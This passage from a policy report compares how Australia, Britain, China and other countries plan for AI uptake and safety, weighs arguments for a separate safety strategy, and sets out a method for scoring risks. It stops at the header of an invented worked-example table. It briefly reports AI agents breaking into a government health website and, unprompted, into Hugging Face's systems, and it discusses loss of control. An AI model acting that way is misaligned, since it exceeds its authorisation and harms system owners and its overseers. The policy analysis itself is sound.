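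The plan does not explain what the institute could do about a dangerous model beyond telling others about it. It also includes no way to judge whether the safety goal is being met. The department proposes to track adoption, skills and responsible practices, using sources such as labour market reports and a tracker of AI adoption, but none of these would show whether serious harms were becoming more or less likely.

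Australia's plan largely leaves the gravest risks to other parts of government. It is separate from the work of the country's defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the Department of Home Affairs leads on national security and AI. New Zealand divides the work in a similar way, but the Australian plan makes the division explicit and names the lead department.

In March 2026 the legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser complained in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the official safety plan "isn't much more than a single dot point". That understates the safety chapter, which takes up about a quarter of the document. Their objection to relying on existing law is stronger. Because AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, it is often hard to establish why they did something, and therefore who is legally responsible for the result. Australian courts have had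 almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law, so a company that wants to know its duties under existing law may have to wait for somebody to sue. Within government, officials already face at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on the use of AI.

Bello y Villarino and Fraser also cite a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its rules but can't foresee which changes it will need. By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. One response is to add safety measures in steps, provided the government notices early enough when the next step is due.

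On 15 July 2026, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and two ministers announced Australian Standards for AI, which they expected to legislate in early 2027. The standards mostly concerned large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently. Artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. An Office of AI opened the same day in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI*, its brief includes legislating the standards and enabling AI training in Australia.

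Within days, six ministers released the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a list of five items ranging from a legal duty of care for AI companies to rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. By then the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems. Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that most of the five items were old proposals that the government had left waiting for months or years. In 2023, for example, a royal commission had recommended regulating automated decisions, and in 2024 the attorney-general had promised consultation on further privacy reform. Fraser found no explanation of how the priorities fitted together or who would make sure that they did.

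The largest change came on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government responded with a plan for binding safety and security duties on every frontier AI company that operates in Australia and, as iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported, a new regulator. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has yet to publish draft legislation, a starting date or a threshold for which models count. The government intends to put the duties into the same AI Standards that in July had dealt mainly with electricity, water and copyright.

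In eleven months, Australia went from relying on existing law to proposing some of the stricter duties that a country without a major frontier developer has considered. The government had already changed direction once. It spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, then abandoned them after a change of minister in May 2025.

In December 2025 ministers could have said what kind of event would lead them to legislate, even though they did not know that an agent would enter a health website the following year. Without such a statement, companies that had read the plan had good reason to expect no new rules, and the timing of the change depended on an accident. A government should be willing to change its plans when it learns something new, but adding to the plan in this way lost much of the predictability for business that had been one of the main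 attractions of relying on existing law.

### Britain: from a strategy to an institute and a budget

Britain wrote about extreme AI risks unusually early. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) had three pillars: the long-term needs of the AI sector, the spread of benefits across the economy, and the governance of AI. In the governance pillar, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better whose aims conflict with those of people. It promised to assess such risks across departments and to work with the security services, the military and researchers on how to prevent catastrophes.

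The passage committed officials to little beyond studying the problem. It neither created nor budgeted for a body to test models. The AI Safety Institute, which the strategy had not called for, came two years later out of the government's preparations for an international summit.

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 is closer to a pure uptake plan. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at the government's request, and ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. Most concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The main safety recommendation is that the government keep supporting and expanding the existing AI Safety Institute. Clifford also recommended requiring regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven growth, but he proposed no matching report on the harms they had prevented.

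Since then the two aims have advanced separately. In January 2026 the government set a goal of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of large, rich democracies. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, repeated it in June in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) and described plans to train 10 million people in AI skills by 2030. She also promised support for companies that check AI systems independently, because trust in AI is "absolutely critical to adoption", an argument Canada also makes. In July the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a taskforce under Lord Vallance to bring AI policy to the centre of government.

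In October the government turned to security and gave a different reason for it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government's first responsibility was to protect the public, and that it couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. If protecting the public is reason enough, a ministry doesn't have to show that a measure will persuade anyone to use AI, so it can more easily justify preparations the public will never see, such as the specialist team Narayan announced for serious incidents with AI agents.

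Later that month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) combined new security spending with funding for chip design, British AI companies and local growth. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, put the package at more than £700 million, with over £415 million for AI security, about £140 million for British-owned capability and over £120 million for growth around the country. More than half of the new money therefore went to security, although Britain's most recent AI plan had been almost entirely about opportunities. These figures leave out some government spending on uptake, since many skills and computing programmes have separate budgets, but they show how far a government's priorities can move without a change in its strategy.

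Despite its title, the Treasury's "ambitious plan" is a list of budget measures. Neither it nor the other 2026 documents are a single plan for uptake and safety. Britain's policy is spread across a strategy from 2021, an action plan from 2025, ministerial speeches, a statement to Parliament, a budget and, most recently, Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). The prime minister sent the letter on 30 November to the committee, which is made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees.

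Bello y Villarino and Fraser call Britain's path "even more erratic" than that of the United States, and think it left Britain in a similar position to Australia. "Erratic" seems a fair description of the documents but is too harsh on the institute, which governments of both main parties have kept and funded since 2023. Britain's experience suggests that a capable institution can give a country some continuity even when its plans keep changing. It helps less with tasks outside the institute's remit, such as preparing hospitals and power companies for an AI failure, because no published plan assigned those to anyone before the announcements of October 2026.

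### China: one document for growth and another for safety

China keeps the two aims in separate documents from separate bodies. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its guidelines for the AI Plus initiative in August 2025. They call for the use of AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and set targets for the uptake of AI agents and smart devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

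China's cybersecurity authorities published the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, within weeks of the AI Plus guidelines. The framework sorts risks into three groups and matches them with technical and regulatory countermeasures: flaws in the technology itself, dangers in how people apply it, and wider effects on society. Version 2.0 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also introduces a way to grade risks by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so the authorities did not have to choose between the two, a question that has occupied their British and American counterparts.

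Because the framework is a separate document, it could discuss the risks at length without having to show that each countermeasure would help the economy. It is also much easier to update than a cabinet document, and a second version came out after only a year.

But the framework is technical guidance for developers, service providers and users, not a full safety strategy. It has no budget, deadlines or legal force of its own, although China has binding AI rules elsewhere. Some of the state's tasks are instead in the growth document, the AI Plus guidelines, where a short passage on safety calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. An official who wants to know how China should prepare for an AI emergency therefore needs both documents. Neither sets a numerical target for safety comparable to the 90% target for uptake.

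### Partial cases and the missing title

The Netherlands has separate domestic and international plans for AI. It has had a domestic action plan since 2019 and a government-wide vision on generative AI since January 2024, and it published an international AI strategy in July 2026. An international strategy is a natural place to settle how a country will work with foreign safety institutes and which global rules it will support. A safety strategy also needs a domestic part, because hospitals, banks and power companies need instructions from their own government.

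Other governments, including those of South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, have put much of the matter into new AI laws. Bello y Villarino and Fraser observe that governments in the region are passing such laws mainly to give themselves the power to respond when they think it necessary. Such a law gives a government the legal power to insist on something, which Canada's safety pillar does not. But it doesn't specify when the government will use that power, or who should prepare for what in the meantime.

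China's framework is the closest in content to a strategy devoted to safety. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) has a title that would suit such a strategy, but it is a speech that Narayan gave at Imperial College London on the day of his statement to Parliament. A government could have every part of a safety strategy without using the name, but none of the countries in the table has yet combined the parts in one published plan.

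| Country | Main documents | Dates | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI for All | June 2026 | One strategy, with safety in the first of six pillars |
| Sweden | Sweden's AI Strategy, with an annexed action plan | February 2026 | General strategy with little on advanced AI |
| New Zealand | New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence | July 2025 | Uptake strategy, with national security work elsewhere |
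| Australia | National AI Plan; AI Standards and consumer safety priorities; proposed duties for frontier developers | December 2025; July 2026; November 2026 | Safety chapter, with later additions |
| Britain | National AI Strategy; AI Opportunities Action Plan; statement to Parliament and budget package | September 2021; January 2025; October 2026 | Short safety passage, then an institute and separate announcements |
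| China | AI Plus guidelines; AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | August 2025; September 2025 | Parallel documents for growth and safety |
| Netherlands | International AI strategy, alongside domestic plans | July 2026 | Separate document for international policy |

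## Arguments for and against a separate safety strategy

No government has yet published a complete safety strategy, so nobody can compare results with and without one. The arguments therefore rest on how ministries behave, on partial cases such as Canada's safety pillar and China's framework, and on older fields such as cybersecurity. Some of these arguments are about money or staff and have little to do with whether safety has its own strategy document.

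### Arguments for a separate document

Economic ministries tend to write the national AI strategy. Prime ministers and voters judge these ministries on growth, so they put their people and money into growth. Safety work costs money now and brings benefits that nobody can count, so it will usually lose when it competes with growth. If all of this is true, a government that wants safety work done should have another body plan it in a separate document.

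New Zealand's strategy fits this account, and so does the history of internet access. The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, identifies many countries that are better connected than the median but lack many cybersecurity measures. ITU thinks they may have put connectivity first because resources were short. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes governments making a similar choice. In the first half of 2025, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, and Texas passed an AI law only after removing every reference to high-risk systems.

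But presidents, governors and legislatures made those choices. A head of government who has lost interest in safety can neglect a separate strategy as easily as a chapter in a general one. Britain is a counterexample to the claim about ministries, because its technology department has run the AI Security Institute while promoting rapid adoption. An economic case can also bring in money for safety. In April 2026 the Australian MP Kate Chaney asked for up to A$100 million a year for her country's AI Safety Institute, and Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* presents this as an investment in a growing industry. A comparison of countries with similar wealth and AI use could settle the matter by showing whether safety programmes under economic ministries get less money or suffer deeper cuts than programmes elsewhere.

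Another argument is that a separate strategy makes omissions obvious. In a broad AI strategy, a minister can express general support for safe AI without committing anyone to act, and few readers will notice. A strategy that covers only safety looks empty unless it names priorities, someone responsible for each and a sum of money. Ministers don't like to publish empty plans, so they will settle these things before publishing.

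Governments often publish incomplete plans, however. China's separate framework has no budget or deadlines, while Canada's safety pillar has money and an institute to spend it. In cybersecurity, where there are more strategies to compare, ITU found that only 85 of the 132 countries with a national strategy had one with all four recommended elements: protection of critical infrastructure, a process for managing the strategy over its lifetime, involvement of outside parties, and an action plan. A gap embarrasses a minister only if an auditor or a parliamentary committee looks for it. Researchers could test the argument fairly easily by counting what share of the promises in separate and combined plans have someone responsible, a budget and a date.

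A safety plan also needs people who have little part in an uptake strategy. Health authorities prepare for epidemics, intelligence agencies monitor hostile states, and grid operators know what happens when a control room loses its software. Their officials will carry out a plan more willingly if they helped write it, but an economic ministry may never have worked with them. The government therefore needs a different drafting process, which usually leads to a different document.

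The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) makes the case on security grounds, without mentioning growth. It argues that Australia needs its own expertise because deregulation in the United States makes developers less likely to deal with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control at the source. Relying on others for that expertise would also give them bargaining power over Australia.

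A government could get the same expertise by asking these agencies to write a chapter. Letting them write the whole document would also be risky, because a small country might end up with a plan for competing with rivals and very little about hospitals. *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for a new US national security strategy for AI. Its objectives include energy security, protection of American technology, talent, and leadership in AI development "while prioritizing safety and security". Much of that would fit into an uptake strategy. The best evidence on whether joint planning helps would come from exercises that simulate a widely used model failing for a day. These could test whether hospital managers, grid operators and security officials know what to do and whom to call, and whether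 they know it more often in countries where they planned together.

The last argument in favour is that safety plans need updating more often than general AI strategies. A long-term target for AI uptake, such as Canada's, would lose its purpose if it changed every year, but a list of dangers from frontier models can be out of date before a strategy's first trainees finish their courses. If both are in one document, the government will revise either the target too often or the list too rarely.

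An annex to the general AI strategy can be updated between editions, which solves most of the problem of outdated safety plans with much less work than a separate strategy. Sweden already has an annexed action plan and a yearly review. Separate strategies can also go out of date. ITU found that countries usually consult outsiders and review their cybersecurity strategies only at the beginning or end of the cycle, so they miss chances to correct them. The argument for separation holds only where a government refuses to change any part of a strategy between editions. Researchers could test this by measuring how many months pass between a published finding about a new risk and a change in the plan under each arrangement.

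### Arguments against

One argument for a single strategy is that the people who buy AI systems should work closely with the people who check them, and in most countries both come from the same small group of specialists. Two strategies tend to produce two committees, which may give a hospital conflicting advice about the same product. Fuelle and Lang conclude that testing, evaluation and governance are the methods for achieving adoption. The Dais, a Canadian policy think tank, also favoured a single plan. Its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* proposed building the adoption part of the strategy on trust and having existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, because no single agency could cover health, finance and national security.

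Yet a separate strategy can also give the work to existing regulators, and the same officials can sit on both committees. When they don't, the two policies can end up disconnected, as in New Zealand, whose AI strategy never mentioned its security programme. Adding a paragraph to each document about the other would have helped more than merging them. Governments can easily check whether separation causes conflicting advice by asking hospitals and banks what instructions they've received, and from whom.

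Sceptics also point out that governments often announce strategies and don't carry them out. Writing one can occupy senior officials for a year. If little follows, that time is wasted, and the country may be worse off because ministers and the public will believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. Denford and colleagues had the same doubt about national AI strategies in general.

This is a serious objection to writing strategies, but it also applies to a safety chapter in a general AI strategy. It would count against a separate safety strategy only if governments carried out a smaller share of the measures in single-topic strategies than in broad ones. National audit offices could check this by reviewing both kinds of strategy two or three years after publication. They could start now with cybersecurity strategies, which are already old enough.

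Small or poor states have difficulty finding people to work on a separate safety strategy. ITU found that many countries in the middle and lower ranks of its cybersecurity index were short of staff, equipment and lasting funding. In 2024, 89% of high-income countries had a national team to respond to computer incidents, compared with 46% of low-income countries. A government that can't staff such a team shouldn't assign five officials to write a document on frontier AI.

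But a government with few staff has more need to set priorities, and a small state's strategy can be only ten pages long. Small countries can also share the work, as some already do through regional response teams for their financial sectors. Wealth seems to matter more than size. Singapore, for example, has about six million people and spends around A$11 million a year on its AI Safety Institute, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions. Before starting, a government should estimate how many working days the strategy would take and what other safety work it would delay.

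The EU's AI Act doesn't prepare hospitals, for example, for failures of their AI systems. A member state can therefore still need a separate safety strategy, even if it leaves out the chapter on developers to avoid duplicating the Act. It could check for other duplication by listing its safety tasks and crossing out those that EU bodies already carry out.

Finally, a chapter with a budget is better than a separate document without one. The institute in Australia's safety chapter has A$29.4 million over four years, whereas China's separate framework has no funding. But this comparison doesn't show whether the same safety measures would get more money in a separate strategy or in a chapter. Britain's experience suggests that the format may not matter much, since more than half of its 2026 budget package for AI went to security although the country had neither a safety strategy nor a recent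 safety chapter.

### Does safety raise uptake?

Many advocates of more safety work claim that it would pay for itself by making people more willing to use AI. If they are right, safety strategies and general AI strategies largely stop conflicting, and every plan to increase AI use should include a safety chapter. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, made this argument in January 2025 when it asked the Treasury for an AI safety institute costing A$8–50 million a year.

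Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) argues that an institute would speed up AI adoption by addressing public concern about safety. In the figures it cites, 69% of Australians were apprehensive about the safety of AI, the highest share in the world, and lack of trust was the main factor restricting adoption. The Tech Council of Australia had estimated that by 2030 fast adoption would be worth 156% more each year than slow adoption, so the submission concludes that the gain would far exceed the cost of the institute.

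The economic case for a safety institute depends on whether safety measures raise or lower AI adoption. Good Ancestors puts the value of AI adoption to Australia at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year by 2030. If slow adoption is worth A$45 billion, fast adoption is worth about A$115 billion, and an institute costing A$50 million would pay for itself by closing less than a thousandth of the gap. But an equally small fall in adoption would cost the country just as much.

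The Tech Council's figure also compares fast and slow adoption, whatever the cause. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* presents what appears to be the same ratio as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust", as if trust explained the whole difference. The submission's other arguments don't depend on this. Good Ancestors thought the government needed its own technical experts, noted that Australia had promised to create an institute, and hoped the country could win a share of a growing market for tools that check AI systems.

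People who trust AI use it more. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Across individuals, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Familiarity breeds trust in AI*, by the public relations firm Edelman, also links trust to use. It reports that more than two thirds of people trust AI in Brazil and China, compared with about 40% or fewer in Germany, Britain and the United States.

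People may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it because it has helped them, and these figures can't show which comes first. Youth, income and training are also associated with both trust and use. If trust were the main cause of use, the two should rise and fall together, but recently they haven't. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues could compare over time, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%, while use at work increased.

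In the United States, chatbot use has also risen while confidence in the government to regulate AI has fallen. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question had changed slightly. It also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, up from 62%. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, found that adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

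This doesn't prove that trust is irrelevant, because use might have grown even faster if people had been less worried. Gillespie and colleagues address the question more directly with a statistical model of employees whose organisations use AI. It estimates how well each factor predicts how often people use AI at work, after controlling for the others. Knowledge and skill in using AI had a weight of 0.46, encouragement from the employer 0.23, and trust 0.05. The model can't separate cause from effect, and it may understate the role of trust if people who trust AI are more willing to learn about it. But if these weights are even roughly right, a government that wants more use should pay for training first.

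People who don't use AI give similar reasons. Pew Research Center found that six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots named lack of interest as a major reason. Inaccurate answers were a major reason for 45%, and 29% didn't know how to use a chatbot. Privacy was also a common worry, so trust matters to many of them. But a safety strategy aimed at cyberattacks and loss of control would do little about wrong answers or personal data. Among Canadian companies that haven't adopted AI, the Dais reports that the vast majority say they have no use for it. The Dais concludes that gaps in knowledge are the main barrier, which is hard to reconcile with its demand that trust be at the centre of the national strategy.

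The argument also assumes that safety measures create trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that people trusted AI more if they believed that current laws were adequate and had confidence in the organisations using it. These beliefs had by far the largest weight (0.62) in their model of trust. In addition, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as monitoring, human oversight and independent checks. But what people say they would do is weak evidence, and someone who already trusts institutions will probably trust their laws and technology too.

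For *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three rounds. They found that lasting differences in political trust strongly predicted how positive people were about AI. If confidence in AI comes largely from long-standing confidence in government, a new strategy may not change it much. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show what happens to AI use.

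One randomised experiment found an effect in the other direction. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI rules, then asked about their plans. Managers who had read about regulation gave more weight to safety, privacy and bias but were less inclined to adopt AI. The working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, reports a smaller effect for rules specific to one industry or agency.

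The managers in the experiment only stated intentions, and they were reacting to rules that might cost their companies money. The experiment shows that the effect on uptake depends on the measure, but not that safety work in general lowers uptake, since a public testing institute or a hospital's backup plan costs those companies nothing. Canada could learn more by introducing its planned certificate for trustworthy AI products in a few randomly chosen industries first and comparing purchases there with purchases elsewhere.

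Trust can also make people careless. In the workplace study, employees with more trust in AI were less likely to check its output or think about its limits, with a weight of −0.24. Responsible governance by employers was associated with slightly less frequent but more careful use. A government pursuing uptake would count the lower use as a drawback, whereas one pursuing safety could count the whole result as a success. A government should therefore not rely on uptake to justify its safety work. If it does, and better studies then find that safety measures have no effect on uptake, the finance ministry will have a good reason to cut them even if they protect people.

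### The analogy with cybersecurity

Most countries already have a separate strategy for cybersecurity, and their governments might reasonably decide that AI safety needs one too. ITU counted 132 out of 194 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy in 2024, up from 107 in 2020, and nine African countries had adopted their first. Its general advice to governments is to adopt a comprehensive strategy with regular updates and a concrete action plan.

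The large number of countries with a strategy doesn't show that strategies work. The index records whether a country has a measure, and ITU warns that it doesn't assess how good the measure is. The average score rose by 27% between editions, but a country gains points for adopting a strategy, so the increase doesn't show whether strategies reduce harm. ITU suggests comparing its scores with data on attacks and vulnerabilities. A proper test would compare each country before and after it adopted a strategy, using measures such as how quickly it restored services after an attack. The test would have to account for rich countries having more to attack and being better at detecting attacks, which can make a well-protected country look worse than a poorly protected one.

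The index also shows that a country can build institutions without a strategy. In 2024, 161 countries had a cybersecurity agency, and at least 29 of them had no strategy. For AI, a government with little time might do better to hire a small team first and let it draft the strategy.

The analogy with cybersecurity is weakest on control. When software has a security flaw, a company in Ghana can usually install the update itself. If a frontier model behaves dangerously, an adopter country can restrict its use or switch to another model, but only the developer can retrain it. A cybersecurity strategy can therefore focus on computers inside the country, while much of an AI safety strategy depends on foreign companies and institutes.

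Cybersecurity is also a much older field. ITU published its first standard for it more than 35 years ago, and 110 countries have a framework for adopting such standards. Officials could learn from over 2,800 reported data breaches in 2023, but catastrophic AI accidents are too rare to learn from in this way. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, adds that advanced AI differs from ordinary technologies because its abilities develop unpredictably, it has many uses, and scientists poorly understand how it works. Ministries can carry out a cybersecurity strategy mostly by applying known methods, while a safety strategy has to fund research into which methods work and will need more frequent corrections.

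AI safety and cybersecurity strategies also deal with some of the same attacks. A criminal who uses AI to break into a power company's network exploits the same weaknesses as one who doesn't, and the same team has to respond. A country with a good cybersecurity strategy has already done part of the work, and could extend that strategy instead of writing a new one. But this would leave out accidents, which a cybersecurity agency may not see as its responsibility.

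### Choosing between a separate document, a chapter and neither

A separate document is the best choice when an economic ministry owns the AI strategy, has shown little interest in safety, and won't revise the strategy for several years. The head of government must also be willing to appoint someone with authority over the health, energy and security ministries, and the finance ministry must provide money before publication. New Zealand meets the first set of conditions, and its next government will decide whether it meets the rest. If the money or the authority is missing, ministers should postpone the document and use the staff time for a backup plan or an exercise.

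A safety chapter in the general AI strategy is better than a separate safety strategy when a government is about to rewrite its AI strategy anyway and the ministry in charge will let security and health officials draft the chapter. The chapter needs its own budget line, so that the ministry can't move the money to training subsidies when funds are short, and a yearly review separate from that of the rest of the strategy. A chapter would also suit a country with few specialists, because the same people can write both parts. Canada is close to this arrangement, though it would need to add preparations for hospitals and utilities.

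Some countries don't need a separate safety strategy. A very small state could add a page on AI to its emergency plan and its cybersecurity strategy, and agree with a larger neighbour on access to test results. An EU member with good emergency planning might need only a short supplement. This works as long as one official keeps track of all these measures. Otherwise, each ministry will assume that another has covered whatever is missing.

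Officials can find out within a few weeks whether their country needs a separate strategy by listing every safety task it needs done and marking those that already have an owner, a budget and a deadline in an existing plan. If 16 out of 20 tasks do, the government should amend the existing plans to cover the other four. If only four do, and the other 16 belong to half a dozen ministries that rarely meet, it probably needs a separate strategy.

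## Choosing which risks to cover

A safety strategy can't deal with every harm that people connect with AI, because each addition takes staff and money from the rest. A government can settle the scope in four steps:

1. List the serious harms that AI could cause in the country.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe each one is.
3. Subtract what existing laws and agencies already take care of.
4. Ask how much of the remainder the country could prevent by its own action.

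Each entry on the list should describe a specific event, because aQcategory like "cyber risk" is too vague to be given a probability. A grid operator can make a reasonable guess at how likely attackers are to use AI to cut off power to 100,000 homes for three days. The expected harm per year, E, is the probability of the event in a given year multiplied by the loss it would cause. For harms that happen all the time, such as fraud with cloned voices, E is the yearly loss.

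The third step depends on what agencies do in practice. A law covers a risk only as far as somebody enforces it, and a crisis plan only as far as staff have practised it. Let u be the share of the harm that nobody covers yet, and p the share of that remainder that national measures could prevent. The harm that a strategy could avert each year is then

V = E × u × p

V is also the most a government should spend on a risk, unless the same measures also help with other problems. If V is $10 million a year, the government shouldn't spend $15 million a year, however frightening the risk is.

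### Two international reports as a starting point

Few governments can collect the evidence for the first two steps on their own, but two groups of scientists have collected much of it for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into eight kinds. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, guided the report, which uses evidence published before December 2025. Four of the risks involve malicious use: scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions, which are unreliable systems and loss of control. The last two are the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

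The other source is the *Preliminary Report* that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and the United Nations says its 40 members serve independently of any government, company or institution. The *Preliminary Report* covers more topics than Bengio and colleagues do, including children's rights, elections, privacy and the environment. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so a government that copies its list should ask its own defence ministry which military risks to add.

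The two reports overlap more than their separate mandates suggest. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the UN panel, which also cites the first report for several of its findings. Their agreement therefore gives a government weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent reports would.

### Evidence on the main groups of risk

AI's growing ability to carry out **cyberattacks** is well documented. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI system in one competition found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In an intrusion reported in November 2025, attackers left 80–90% of the work to AI and stepped in only for the main decisions. At that time, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that by the following summer,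 OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best success rate on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders gain from the same ability. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A country benefits from these fixes only if its hospitals and power companies install the updates before attackers use the flaws.

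The likelihood of a damaging attack is harder to estimate than the ability to launch one. Bengio and colleagues note that reported attacks are increasing, but better detection also raises the count, and few incident reports establish what AI contributed.

For **biological weapons**, the evidence is more mixed. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier experiments found small effects or none, but they used older models and had few participants. Someone with good instructions would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

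The UN panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about this risk. More research may not settle the matter soon, because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaty against biological weapons. Officials will have to work with a wide range of estimates and favour measures that are useful even if the risk proves small, such as better disease surveillance, which also helps against natural outbreaks.

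Any estimate of the risk of **loss of control** depends on how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues count only cases with no clear way back. They judged that the systems of late 2025 weren't capable of causing such a case, and found that some experts consider one implausible while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. The UN panel set a lower threshold in a brief published in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Hindustan Times, the panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

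Loss of control is far more likely under the panel's definition, and the typical case is far less severe. A government that takes the probability from one definition and the loss from the other will badly misestimate the expected loss, E. It would do better to make two entries, one for agents that escape their operators' control for days and damage other people's systems, and one for a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

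Officials can learn something about the second kind of event from the first. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports that the panel doubted whether operators could keep control of future agents that plan better or work longer without supervision. More than 20 countries signed an open letter that month insisting that AI remain under human control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. The letter shows that governments are concerned, but it shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of the probability.

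**Malfunctions in important services** are the easiest risk to measure, if hospitals and agencies record them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Systems have since become more reliable, but no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for the most critical uses. Systems that different organisations build on the same underlying model may also fail at the same time, and a hospital can't discover that risk by testing only its own system.

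AI systems are more likely to malfunction in languages with fewer speakers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak Tigrinya.

The **wider harms to work, democracy and children** differ so much that they need separate entries. On work, the panel cites Danish data showing almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring, and American data showing a relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. If large job losses come, the main remedies will be retraining and unemployment benefits, which labour ministries already run.

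On democracy, the two reports differ in emphasis. The UN panel warns that AI is eroding people's shared sense of what is real. It cites an experiment in which a chatbot built to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, and report that AI produced only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading. Both could be right, because people in an experiment have agreed to read the message, while a propagandist must first get voters' attention.

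The evidence of harm to children is much firmer. The panel reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The panel also describes court cases alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides among minors.

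Scientists generally know most about harms that are already common and least about those that could kill the most people. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. Measures taken early may not work, but proof may come too late. A safety strategy that covered only well-documented risks would therefore almost certainly exclude the catastrophic ones.

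### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an adopter country of five million people, with an annual output of about $200 billion, scores four risks. All the figures are invented to show the method. The last risk uses the stricter definition of loss of control.

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected harm per year (E) | Share not already covered (u) | Share national action could prevent (p) | Harm averted per year (V) |
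|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
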